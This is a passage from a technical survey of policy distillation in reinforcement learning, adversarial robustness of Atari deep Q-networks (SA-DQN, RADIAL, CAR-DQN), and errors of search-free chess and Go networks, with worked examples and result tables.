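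In this example, a student copied a good teacher and earned the maximum score in testing, but still had a mistake that causes it to lose. Weighting by spread can therefore leave a serious error in a state that the student rarely visits. The example doesn't show that a near-tie caused the error, because the teacher's action gaps in that region are unknown.

An independent reproduction published under the same title, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also produced perfect trees for cart-pole and toy Pong. It found that both of VIPER's changes to DAgger, the weighting and the earlier handover from teacher to student, improved performance. It also corrected the formula that described the game to the solver, which was trivially true as printed because it joined conditions with "or" instead of "and".

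The advantage of spread weights is much less impressive on harder games. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced roughly 40,000 students, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. About 400 of them played Atari games using lists of the objects on screen as input. On these games, the spread-weighted method did better than plain DAgger, but with either method the average student recovered only a small fraction of the teacher's lead over random play.

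### Weighting by certainty

Stieger's (2025) TU Wien thesis, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, at first appears to contradict VIPER. Stieger weighted the training states by the teacher's certainty and found no improvement over plain CART. On three standard control tasks, the trees trained with certainty weights solved 29.4% of runs and the unweighted trees solved 29.2%, a difference easily explained by chance.

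However, Stieger weighted states by the teacher's largest action probability, not by the action spread. He computed this probability by applying a softmax to the teacher's action values, or took it directly from teachers that output one. With two actions it depends only on the gap, and adding a very bad third action hardly changes it. In the vehicle example, the weight is 0.55 on the open road, 0.52 at the fork and 1.00 at the gate, so the fork has the lowest weight even though a wrong action there can make the vehicle hit the pillar.

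Certainty weights also vary too little to change much. They can't fall below one divided by the number of actions, so with two actions no state can weigh more than twice as much as another, whereas the spreads in the example differ by a factor of 500. In the collection of 1,000 states above, certainty weights would give forks 1.9% of the total weight, compared with 2% without weighting, so the result should be close to that of plain CART.

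Stieger also tried the reverse, weighting by one minus the certainty. This weight is nearly zero at the gate, where two of three actions end in a crash, so training would barely penalize the tree's errors there. Over all settings, these trees did slightly but significantly worse than plain CART, solving 28.2% of runs. They did better only at a depth of two questions, where they solved 1.9% of runs and plain CART solved 1.0%.

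The thesis also differs from VIPER in that all its training states came from the teacher's own runs, so it provides little evidence about weighting by spread on states that the student reaches. But it provides good evidence that agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of success. In a lunar-landing task, trees chose the teacher's action about 70% of the time and almost never landed successfully. Trees for driving a car out of a valley agreed with their teachers in over 95% of states, yet solved their task less often than some cart-pole trees with lower agreement.

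### Grouping states with similar action values

A decision tree takes the same action in every state that ends at the same leaf, so distillation can also be seen as grouping states that can share an action with little loss of value. *RGMDT* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) builds trees this way. It criticizes VIPER's guarantee for depending on the number of samples and not covering trees with a fixed size limit, which people who need a readable controller usually want.

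Their method lists the action values of each state as a vector and groups states whose vectors point in similar directions. The *cosine distance* between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For a tree with L leaves, the loss relative to the teacher is at most of the order of

√(ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1)) × Q_max,

where ε is the average cosine distance between a state's vector and the average vector of its leaf, and Q_max is the length of the longest vector. For several controllers acting together, the bound is multiplied by their number.

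The vehicle example shows why comparing action-value vectors by direction is sensible. Suppose half the states on a road have values of 10.0 for straight and 9.8 for right, and the other half have the reverse. The two groups' vectors are almost parallel, with an ε of about 0.00005. Putting all these states in one leaf loses 0.1 per decision on average, and √ε × Q_max is also 0.1. The vectors for the fork and the gate have a cosine distance of 1.23, so the method would keep them apart. The method therefore merges near-ties and separates states where a shared action would be disastrous, without a manually set weight.

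The role of tree size in the bound is less clear. The theorem divides by a number that grows with the tree's depth, but when Chen and colleagues discuss their experiments, they quote a version that multiplies by the depth. They also argue, more intuitively, that extra leaves allow tighter groups and so reduce ε.

The method did best when trees were small and data scarce. It was the only method whose four-leaf trees completed the task in a difficult maze. On a simulated hopping robot, with 80,000 samples and 64 nodes, it scored 777, compared with 453 for the best of three other tree methods. With 800,000 samples it lost this advantage, scoring 459 compared with 490 for the best alternative. The other methods in the single-controller tests only imitated recorded teacher runs, so these results don't show whether grouping by value beats weighting by spread.

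### States that the teacher never visits

A student trained only on its teacher's runs learns what to do in the states the teacher visits. If the student makes a mistake, it may reach states that the data don't contain. For example, a student driver may end up in a ditch, which never appears in the data if the teacher drives perfectly.

If a student cannot recover from its errors, the harm grows faster than the length of the run. Suppose a student errs in 0.1% of the states on the teacher's path and earns nothing from its first error onward. On average, it forfeits the rewards of 4.9 steps in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 steps in a run of 200, nearly four times as many. A student that recovered immediately would forfeit the rewards of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

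DAgger and VIPER deal with this by letting the student choose the actions while the teacher labels the states the student reaches. In Czarnecki and colleagues' tests on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, students that collected their own states matched the teacher's reward in about a third as many training steps as students that watched the teacher. The advantage shrank as the teacher acted more randomly, because a random teacher reaches many of the same states as the student. Kohler and colleagues tested larger problems, and DAgger also beat training on the teacher's runs alone on standard control tasks and simulated robots.

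The students in the grid worlds stored a separate entry for every state, so they could eventually copy the teacher perfectly. A small tree or network can't, so the choice of states affects its final policy as well as how fast it learns.

When the student chooses the actions during training, each update also changes which states it visits next. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the usual updates then don't descend any fixed loss. They still converge when the student's policy is stored as a table over states, but can cycle forever once the student also learns from rewards. Adding a reward term that accounts for future disagreement with the teacher removes the problem.

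### When the student's own runs mislead

Liu and colleagues showed in October 2026 that student-visited states can also mislead. They studied the *reverse* KL divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, and summed it over the student's own runs.

When the teacher's probabilities come from a softmax and the student always takes one action, the student's reverse KL divergence is −ln of the teacher's probability for that action. At the fork, with a temperature of 1, this loss is 0.64 for left, 0.74 for right and 100.64 for the pillar. The losses for right and the pillar exceed the loss for left by 0.1 and 100, exactly their shortfalls in action value. Reverse KL therefore keeps the information about severity that the sharpened softmax of Rusu and colleagues discards, and it doesn't need VIPER's assumption that every mistake is as bad as the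 worst one.

A student's average loss is hard to estimate because common methods compare candidate students on states that earlier students visited. Suppose a careful student reaches a narrow gate once in 1,000 runs and loses 100 there, for an average loss of 0.1. A reckless student reaches the gate in half its runs and loses 10 each time, for an average of 5. If the reckless student collects the data, half the recorded runs contain the gate, so the careful student's average loss appears to be 50, ten times the reckless student's.

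Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen with just two candidates and two steps. If training starts with the bad candidate, it keeps collecting data that make the good one look worse, so the bad one wins every comparison. Their remedy multiplies each recorded loss by a factor, which is the probability that the candidate would have reached that point divided by the probability that the student who collected the data would have. The factor is capped at 1. In the example, the factor for the careful student is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which brings its loss back to 0.1. The method also caps the total loss counted in any one run.

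Recordings of the teacher are enough to get the best possible guarantee, without any student runs, if the loss from each run is capped at 1. Without the cap, a few states that a good student would never reach can dominate the comparison. The theory also assumes that the teacher would produce any run a student might, even if only rarely. This assumption may explain why the theory seems to conflict with the grid-world results, where the advantage of student runs was smallest for teachers that acted more randomly.

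That assumption leaves a controller that must avoid a disaster with a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee weakens in proportion to a number B, which limits how improbable a student's run can be under the teacher's policy. If a candidate student might hit the pillar, B is at least about 100 at a temperature of 1 and about 10,000 at the temperature of 0.01 that worked best on Atari.

Learning from student runs can require far more data if the teacher gives only its probability for the action the student took, rather than its probabilities for all actions, because the student may never try the action the teacher rates most probable. Recordings of the teacher avoid this problem because they show which actions the teacher takes. All of these results are theoretical, and the method for student runs keeps a separate score for every candidate, which isn't feasible for a neural network.

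### Measuring lost reward instead of disagreement

A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. When Czarnecki and colleagues altered a teacher so that it chose the wrong action in a quarter of states, students that copied it fully scored about 2 to 4 points. Students that copied it only where the teacher's expected return was higher than their own scored about 7, the same as the unaltered teacher.

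Some researchers therefore optimize the student's reward directly. *SPOT* (2025) calls this approach promising for decision trees, since a tree trained on its own returns can outperform one that imitates a complex policy.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) combines the two approaches on a key-and-door puzzle small enough to list all 16,944 reachable states. The student is a list of logical rules. After imitation, a program edits the rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the exactly calculated return. The edited rules reached the best possible return in all 15 repetitions, even when the teacher had stopped training early and was worse.

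The puzzle also shows that a disagreement rate alone is a poor measure of the student's performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the standard bound based on that rate guarantees nothing once the student disagrees with the teacher in 1% of visits. Garrido-Merchán replaced it with a sum over the states where the two disagree, each weighted by how often the teacher visits it and by how much better the teacher's action is there. This bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter. It requires an exact model and a complete list of states, so it isn't available for cart-pole, where positions and speeds are continuous. On cart-pole, the rule lists earned less reward than trees from CART and VIPER in all 15 repetitions.

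## Experiments with disturbed inputs, and training that resists them

A controller with accurate values for every state can still choose wrongly if it misreads the state it is in. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that hits a wall because it planned its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The error leaves the car's true state unchanged but causes the network to evaluate a different one.

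If s is the true state and s + δ is the reading, the error in the estimate for action a is

Q(s + δ, a) − Q⋆(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Q⋆(s, a)] + [Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s, a)].

The first bracket is the ordinary approximation error, and the second is how much the disturbance δ shifts the network's output. The flip condition from the first section applies to their sum.

Small changes to an image can add up to a large shift in the estimated gap because there are so many pixels. Most of the Atari networks in this section take in a screen of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. Suppose changing one pixel by one brightness step out of 255 moves the estimated gap by 0.00001. An attacker who changes every pixel by one step, each in the harmful direction, narrows the gap by 0.07, which is more than the average gap of 0.04 that Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically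 move the gap by about 0.0008, 84 times less.

### When a disturbance cannot change the action

Given a limit on the disturbance, a program can compute a lower and an upper bound on each of the network's outputs. If the greedy action's lower bound is higher than every other action's upper bound, no allowed disturbance can change the choice. *Interval bound propagation* gets such bounds with little computation. It replaces each input with the range it may lie in and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer.

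For example, suppose a tiny network reads x, the vehicle's distance in metres from the right edge of the road. It has two hidden units and two outputs:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)
- value of keeping straight = 9 + 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂
- value of drifting right = 9.5 + 0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂

At x = 1 both hidden units equal 1, which gives the earlier values of 10.0 and 9.8. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.05, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0.95 and 1.05. Keeping straight is then worth at least 9 + 0.45 + 0.475 = 9.925, and drifting right is worth at most 9.5 + 0.88 − 0.475 = 9.905, so the vehicle keeps straight for any sensor error up to 0.05.

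| Sensor error up to | Lower bound, straight | Upper bound, right | Guaranteed? | Smallest actual lead of straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 9.925 | 9.905 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.10 m | 9.850 | 10.010 | no | 0.04 |
| 0.15 m | 9.775 | 10.115 | no | −0.04 |

With an error of up to 0.10 m the test fails, although no allowed reading changes the action. One reason is that the bounds treat the hidden units as independent, when both depend on x. Another is that the test compares the lowest value of keeping straight with the highest value of drifting right, which occur at different readings. Passing the test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the action to stay the same. The test also covers only stability, so a network that gives driving into a wall a much higher value than any other action passes too.

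A network can pass the test if its action-value gaps are wide or if its values change little with the input. The training methods below encourage one or both of these properties.

### SA-DQN and RADIAL

Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the loss of a deep Q-network. For each training state, it looks for the allowed disturbance that does most to help a rival action overtake the greedy one. The penalty is

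max(highest rival value − value of the greedy action, −c),

with both values computed at that disturbance. It keeps falling until the greedy action leads by c even in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues describe c only as a small positive constant. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, put it at 1 and object that this distorts the values wherever the natural gap is smaller. On the open road, where the true gap is 0.2, the network can reach a lead of 1 only by getting at least one value wrong. In an episode of Freeway, they found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its returns.

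Their own method, RADIAL, asks for a separation that depends on the actions. Let D be the undisturbed value of the action taken minus that of a rival, or zero if the rival is worth more. The penalty for that rival is

D × max(0, rival's upper bound − lower bound of the action taken + D/2).

The penalty is zero once the bounds are at least half the natural difference apart. With a sensor error of 0.05 on the open road, it is 0.2 × (9.905 − 9.925 + 0.1) = 0.016. The choice of one half strongly affects scores in some games. In Road Runner, the undisturbed score was 44,495 with one half, 20,385 with one quarter and 4,870 with three quarters.

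The factor D makes RADIAL tolerant of harmless flips. At the fork, D is 0.1 for the right branch and 100 for the pillar, so training puts far more weight on keeping the pillar's value clear of the best one. RADIAL's weighting is finer than VIPER's, which treats every wrong action in a state as equally bad. But D comes from the network's own estimates, so RADIAL can't protect against a danger that is missing from those estimates.

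Both groups tested their methods on four Atari games with *projected gradient descent*, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the preferred action look worse while keeping each pixel within a limit. They trained the robust networks against changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Oikarinen and colleagues report these average scores over 20 runs:

| Game | Disturbance | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
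|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | none | 1,325.5 | 1,237.6 | 1,349.5 |
| | 1/255 | 29.5 | 1,237.0 | 1,349.5 |
| | 5/255 | 0 | 1,130.0 | 1,182.5 |
| Freeway | none | 33.9 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| | 1/255 | 0 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| | 5/255 | 0 | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| Pong | none | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 1/255 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 5/255 | −20.9 | −19.8 | 21.0 |
| Road Runner | none | 43,390 | 45,870 | 44,495 |
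| | 1/255 | 0 | 44,300 | 44,445 |
| | 5/255 | 0 | 3,350 | 23,820 |

Changing the input by a single brightness step ruins the ordinary network's performance. The robust networks lose almost nothing against disturbances of the size they were trained for, and RADIAL holds up better against larger ones. Adding attacked frames to the training data is not enough to make a network robust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a network trained that way still scored −21 in Pong under attack.

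Some networks are less fragile even without robust training. A3C, which learns action probabilities directly, still scored 21.0 in Pong and 1,102.5 in Bank Heist at a disturbance level of 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to a different network architecture and partly to A3C's more random training, so the result can't be credited to the absence of action values.

The attack acts on every frame, so we can't tell from these scores whether the ordinary network lost through thousands of small mistakes or a few serious ones. Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't separate the two either. It bounds the loss by the largest change in action probabilities that a disturbance can cause, multiplied by 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. For a greedy controller, that change is 1 if a disturbance can flip the action in any state and 0 otherwise, so a flip between two good lanes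 counts as much as a turn into a wall. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a single possible flip raises the bound from 0 to 19,802, though no policy can lose more than 200.

Counting stable actions has the same weakness. At 1/255 in Pong, the bounds guaranteed that SA-DQN's action would not change in any frame, and guaranteed the same for RADIAL in only 89% of frames. Yet of the two, only RADIAL survived the stronger attack. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose *Greedy Worst-Case Reward*, the total reward when the controller takes, at each step, the lowest-valued action that the bounds can't rule out. In Road Runner at 1/255, SA-DQN scores 0 on this measure and RADIAL scores 45,770. SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the actual attack, so either its bounds are very loose or the attack missed much worse disturbances.

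The attack may be a weak test of robustness, because it is designed to change the action regardless of the effect on reward. In Freeway, it slightly raised RADIAL's score. Oikarinen and colleagues take such cases as evidence that stronger attacks are possible.

### CAR-DQN and the claim that the best action rarely changes

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under the strongest allowed disturbance, there may be no policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without disturbance earns no reward when an adversary swaps the observations, while acting at random still earns some.

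In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such cases are rare in practice. They assume that a state and every allowed misreading of it have the same best action under the correct optimal values. The policy that is best without an attack is then also best under attack, so robustness need not reduce performance.

To justify the assumption, they show examples of attacked Atari frames and prove that, if the optimal values are continuous almost everywhere, exceptions occur only within the disturbance limit r of a tie or a jump in the values. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at about r^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This estimate is right if ties and jumps are isolated points. If they form a surface, as they do where the best action changes from steering left to steering right, the volume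 shrinks only in proportion to r.

A small volume can also contain many of the states that a controller visits. A vehicle that steers back towards the lane's centre whenever it drifts to either side spends most of its time near the boundary between two actions. Flips there reduce the return only slightly. The assumption is more dangerous at a jump, such as the last point at which the vehicle can swerve around the pillar, where a misreading of a few centimetres could reduce the return by 100.

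If the best policy is robust, the fragility of trained networks must come from errors in learning. Li and colleagues prove that a small average error doesn't prevent this fragility. Suppose a network chooses wrongly only in strips of road one millimetre wide, spaced 20 centimetres apart. It is right on 99.5% of the road, but wherever the vehicle is, a sensor error of up to 10 centimetres can make it appear to be inside a strip. A small maximum error prevents this in their example, because the network can then choose wrongly only near the true boundaries between actions.

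Their method, CAR-DQN, is therefore designed to reduce the largest errors. For each recorded step, it finds the disturbance that moves the estimate furthest from its target, and gives steps with larger errors exponentially more weight. One set of CAR-DQN networks scored almost the same under the 1/255 attack as without it: 21.0 in Pong (21.0 undisturbed), 33.2 in Freeway (33.3), 1,356.5 in Bank Heist (1,356.0) and 48,230 in Road Runner (49,500). The clearest gain over earlier methods was in Road Runner, where SA-DQN scored 44,960 in the same study. A 2025 extension, CAR-RL, also applies the idea to methods that learn action probabilities.

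Most of the benefit of Li and colleagues' training method seems to come from searching for the worst disturbance around each state, and the extra weight on bad steps adds a smaller improvement. In a test that kept this search but averaged the error over the recorded steps, the network scored 36,760. Training only on the single worst step in each batch gave 24,540. Li and colleagues present a different comparison as proof that the maximum error is necessary, in which networks trained on the average error scored 0 in Road Runner under attack. But those networks also trained without disturbances, so two things changed at once.

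### Brightness, blur and small shifts

Real cameras rarely produce the finely tuned patterns used in attacks. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested the robust networks SA-DQN and RADIAL with simpler changes to the image. In Bank Heist, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction reduced both networks' scores by 100% and an ordinary network's score by 99%. Rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had about the same effect.

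Korkmaz concludes that ordinary networks are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The best support comes from tests that varied the size of the change to the input. Over a wide range of brightness settings, an adversarially trained network's score collapsed while an ordinary one's barely fell. The results at fixed sizes were more mixed. With blurred input, the ordinary network and RADIAL lost about 98% of their Bank Heist scores, but SA-DQN lost only 0.3%. In Pong, SA-DQN lost 81% with blurred input, RADIAL 90% and the ordinary network 100%.

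A one-pixel shift changes the pixels along an object's edge by far more than 1/255, so these failures don't contradict the guarantees, but they do limit how useful the guarantees are on a road. Oikarinen and colleagues say their method doesn't address changed conditions. They also avoid the common term "certified defense" because this kind of training can't certify a network's behaviour on inputs it hasn't seen.

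### Students that are steadier than their teachers

Distillation can make a controller more robust even when its teacher is fragile. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) trained new networks on the recorded experience of already trained deep Q-networks. Some students learned to match all the teacher's action values using a squared-error loss, and others learned to imitate its actions. The researchers then added Gaussian noise to Atari screens and checked whether each network still chose the same action.

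Both kinds of student kept their action more often than the teacher did, and the students that imitated actions kept it most often. The ranking was the same when the researchers blended two screens and checked whether the network chose the action it had chosen for one of them. The students that imitated actions also matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of four games.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's early training. The teacher's first targets vary sharply from state to state, so its network learns to treat neighbouring states separately. A student trained from scratch on the finished values or actions never has to fit those early targets, and its outputs vary more smoothly. The test is limited because random noise is far weaker than an attack of the same size, as the pixel arithmetic above shows, and because a policy that always chose the same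 action would get a perfect score for consistency.

Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested students with real attacks after training them without any attacked frames. Their loss rewards a student for giving high probability to the teacher's action and spreading the rest evenly over the other actions, which widens the lead over the closest rival. For example, if the teacher's action gets 60% and there are three others, its lead is 20 percentage points when one rival gets the remaining 40%, but 46.7 points when each rival gets 13.3%. A second term penalizes the loss for changing quickly with the input, so the method aims to keep the action stable both by widening the lead and by reducing sensitivity to the input.

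| Game | Student, undisturbed | Student, 1/255 | Student, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,622 |
| Boxing | 74.2 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 33.5 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Road Runner | 29,252 | 32,076 | 32,396 |

These scores are for a ten-step attack. Under such attacks the teachers' scores fell to nearly 0 in Freeway and Road Runner and to −21 in Pong, so the students were much more robust. The trade-off was that the students scored below their teachers on undisturbed screens in Boxing and Road Runner.

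All the attacks in this study follow the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which its output changes fastest. The second term of the loss shrinks that gradient, and Qu and colleagues note that this makes attacks harder to construct. An attack can therefore fail because the gradient is too small to guide it, even when a harmful disturbance exists. They argue that the wider lead reduces this problem, but an attack that doesn't need gradients would be a better test of that claim.

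Like the sharpened softmax of Rusu and colleagues, the even spread discards information about how bad each mistake would be. At the fork, a disturbance strong enough to overcome the preferred action's lead could send the vehicle down the right-hand branch or into the pillar.

### The ranking of the other actions

Robust training has a similar side effect on networks that learn action values. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz had trained networks play Atari games but forced them to take their second-ranked action in a random share of states. The robustly trained SA-DQN lost more of its score than an ordinary network. In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) extended the test to RADIAL and CAR-DQN and also forced each network to take its lowest-ranked action.

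The table gives the average share of the score lost as the share of forced actions rises from none to all:

| Game | Robust: second-ranked | Robust: last-ranked | Ordinary: second-ranked | Ordinary: last-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| Road Runner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

In the robust networks, the action with the lowest estimated value did less harm than the action with the second-highest in all three games. The ordinary networks ranked these two actions correctly, though only narrowly in Freeway. Korkmaz also found that robust training widened the estimated gap and inflated the values, so the wider gap came with less accurate estimates.

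The SA-DQN penalty can reorder the lower-ranked actions because it acts on whichever action is closest in value to the best one. Korkmaz gives a problem with three actions in which the penalty falls when the best action's value rises and the second-best action's value drops. For example, if the values are 1, 0.10 and 0.09, the network can lower the penalty by changing them to 1.06, 0.094 and 0.095. The best action still ranks first, but the other two have switched places.

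Another of Korkmaz's proofs shows that forbidding every flip can make the value estimates much less accurate. Two actions are worth 0.005 and 0 in one state, and 0.8 and 1.0 in another state at a distance of 1. A linear formula that fits all four values exactly changes its preferred action when a disturbance of 0.025 moves the first state towards the second. A formula that instead assigns 0.8 and 0.7 in the first state keeps its choice under disturbances of up to 0.05, but its value for the best action is 160 times too high, even though choosing the other action there would lose only 0.005. This is a good argument for RADIAL's tolerance of flips between actions of similar value.

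The forced-action test has weaknesses as a measure of accuracy. An action value estimates the return after a single deviation from the policy, but most of the test forces many deviations in one game. A robust network may also lose more when forced to take its second-ranked action because that action is actually much worse in the states it visits. Neither point easily explains why the last-ranked action did less harm than the second-ranked one in the same network. A more practical objection is that a greedy controller uses only the top-ranked action, and the robust networks kept their scores under attack.

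The ranking of actions starts to matter once a disturbance exceeds the limit or another program uses the ranking. Greedy Worst-Case Reward picks the action with the lowest estimated value, so if the network misorders the actions, it may not pick the most harmful one. The same misordering would distort VIPER's weights if the teacher were a robust network.

In Bank Heist, Oikarinen and colleagues' attack seems to do more than swap the top two actions when their values are nearly equal. At 1/255, it took 98% of an ordinary network's score, whereas Korkmaz's ordinary network lost no more than 55% even when it took its second-ranked action in a large share of states. The comparison is rough because the networks and test conditions differ. The attack probably also pushes the controller into actions that it would normally rank much lower, which takes a large error in the estimated action values,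 even though the change to the picture is tiny.

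## Evidence from chess and Go networks that move without search

Scores from attacks on Atari networks rarely show which action was wrong or how much worse it was than the best one. In chess and Go, a strong engine can estimate both for nearly any position, and some endgames have exact solutions. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, worth 1, ½ or 0. The true action gap is therefore either zero or at least half a point. Gaps of a percent or less exist only in estimates, such as a network's predicted chance of winning.

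Most strong chess and Go programs combine a network with *search*, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. Without search, the program plays whichever move the network ranks highest, as a greedy controller does, so errors in the ranking go uncorrected.

### Copying a chess engine's values

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled the search engine Stockfish 16 into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion action values. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted these scores with the formula

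win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The network learned to predict the bin for each position and move. To play, it computes an expected win percentage for every legal move and takes the highest.

The largest network reached a blitz Elo rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points.

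A smaller version, trained on a tenth of the games, chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 63% of test positions but solved 83% of chess puzzles, which require a sequence of correct moves. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move at each step, while ordinary positions often have several good ones. The contrast fits the flip condition, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't sort the errors by the size of the gap, so the link is an inference.

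With equal amounts of data, networks that learned action values or position values both rated about 250 points above one that learned only to imitate the engine's best move. In the Atari experiments of Rusu and colleagues, imitation had worked better than fitting the values with a squared error. The choice of loss may explain part of the difference, since the share of best moves fell from 61.8% to 58.9% when Ruoss and colleagues replaced the bins with a squared error.

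Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop, and its opponent's reply won a piece. Losing a piece usually weakens a player's position far more than choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal moves.

### When every move wins

Win percentages compress large advantages. Gaining a pawn raises the win percentage from 50% to 59% in an even position, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% for a player who is already 15 pawns ahead. The top bin starts at 99.2%, so it holds every position with an advantage of more than about 13 pawns. Ruoss and colleagues also assigned 100% to every forced mate, however long. In these positions the teacher's values are almost or exactly tied, so small errors in the student determine which move it plays.

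In one game, a network could force mate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower mate. That choice alone does not give up the win. But the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different plan on the next turn and keep postponing the mate. Each extra move is also another chance to make a real mistake. If that chance is 0.2% per move, the risk is 0.6% over three moves and 9.5% over 50. This build-up of small mistakes is the first of the three ways the theorems allow harm.

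Repetition can turn such a delay into a draw, because a player can claim one when the same position occurs three times. The network's input contains the current board but not the earlier ones. Suppose White can play a rook move that starts a forced mate, or a king move that leads to a position from earlier in the game. The network gives the rook move 99.7% and the king move 99.8%:

| Move | Network's estimate | Correct value, position new | Correct value, third occurrence | Estimate after the fix |
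|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move, starts the mate | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| King move, mate still possible later | 99.8% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the king move leads to a new position, the two moves are equally good, because White can still mate afterwards. If it completes a threefold repetition, White draws instead of winning, and the true gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the rook move. The estimated gap is still 0.1 points in favour of the king move. More training can't correct this, because the network receives the same input in both cases.

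To fix the repetition problem, the program checks before each move whether it would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, replaces the network's estimate with 50%. In the example, it then plays the rook move. The program checks only one move ahead, so an opponent may still be able to force a repetition.

The researchers used a different fix for aimless play in won positions. If the network's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. This gives the program a consistent plan, but it means the program relies on search in these positions.

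The ties follow directly from how Ruoss and colleagues prepared the training data. They didn't measure the network's gaps in these positions or report how many wins it spoiled, so the effect on its results is inferred. They suggest this effect as one of three reasons the network rated lower against programs than against humans, since programs don't resign lost games as humans often do. The other two are the network's tactical blunders and differences between the groups of players.

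Another remedy is to make slower wins worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, mate in three would be worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951, a gap more than twice as wide as a bin. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, added an output that predicts how many moves remain. One intended use, according to the release announcement (Lc0, 2020), is to help search take the shorter route to a win.

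### A close second in policy probability

Leela's networks have two main outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, which is trained to match how often a search tried that move. The *value* output estimates the result of the game from a given position. When Leela plays from the policy alone, it takes the most probable move. Another move can be almost as probable but worth far more, so a narrow lead in the policy does not imply a small action-value gap.

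*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position in which Leela's policy assigned its highest probability, 50.4%, to a losing pawn move. The value output estimated a 90.3% chance of winning for the correct move.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) examined the errors of its base network, a released Leela model, on 100,000 puzzles. The network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions. In 71% of those errors, it gave the correct move the second-highest probability.

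The researchers published values for individual moves in six positions. In five of them, the network's own value output scored the winning move 17 to 50 percentage points higher than the move the policy chose. In one of these, a queen sacrifice scored 100% and the alternatives at most 62%, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. In the sixth, the value output was also wrong, giving the winning move 3% and the others 6% to 7%. These gaps were measured, but six illustrative positions are not enough to establish how common each pattern is.

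Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further through self-play, with a penalty for dropping moves that the base network rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength had stayed level or risen slightly.

The policy's margins predicted which errors this training could correct. Training corrected 29% of the errors where the solution ranked second, 11% where it ranked third and none where it ranked sixth or lower. The wrong move's median lead was 6.5 percentage points where training corrected the error and 24 points where it didn't. After this training, the network solved 1,405 puzzles that the base network had failed, but failed 383 that the base network had solved. A narrow lead in the policy therefore shows that further training can easily change the choice, but not how much worse the wrong move is.

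The researchers also trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 260 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the base network. In nearly every puzzle position, a wrong move is much worse than the right one, so training on puzzles resembles an extreme form of VIPER's weighting by action spread. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the training positions and those the network reaches in its own games. The results don't show whether the puzzle-trained network lost through many slightly inferior moves or a few blunders.

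### Winning moves that the last layers override

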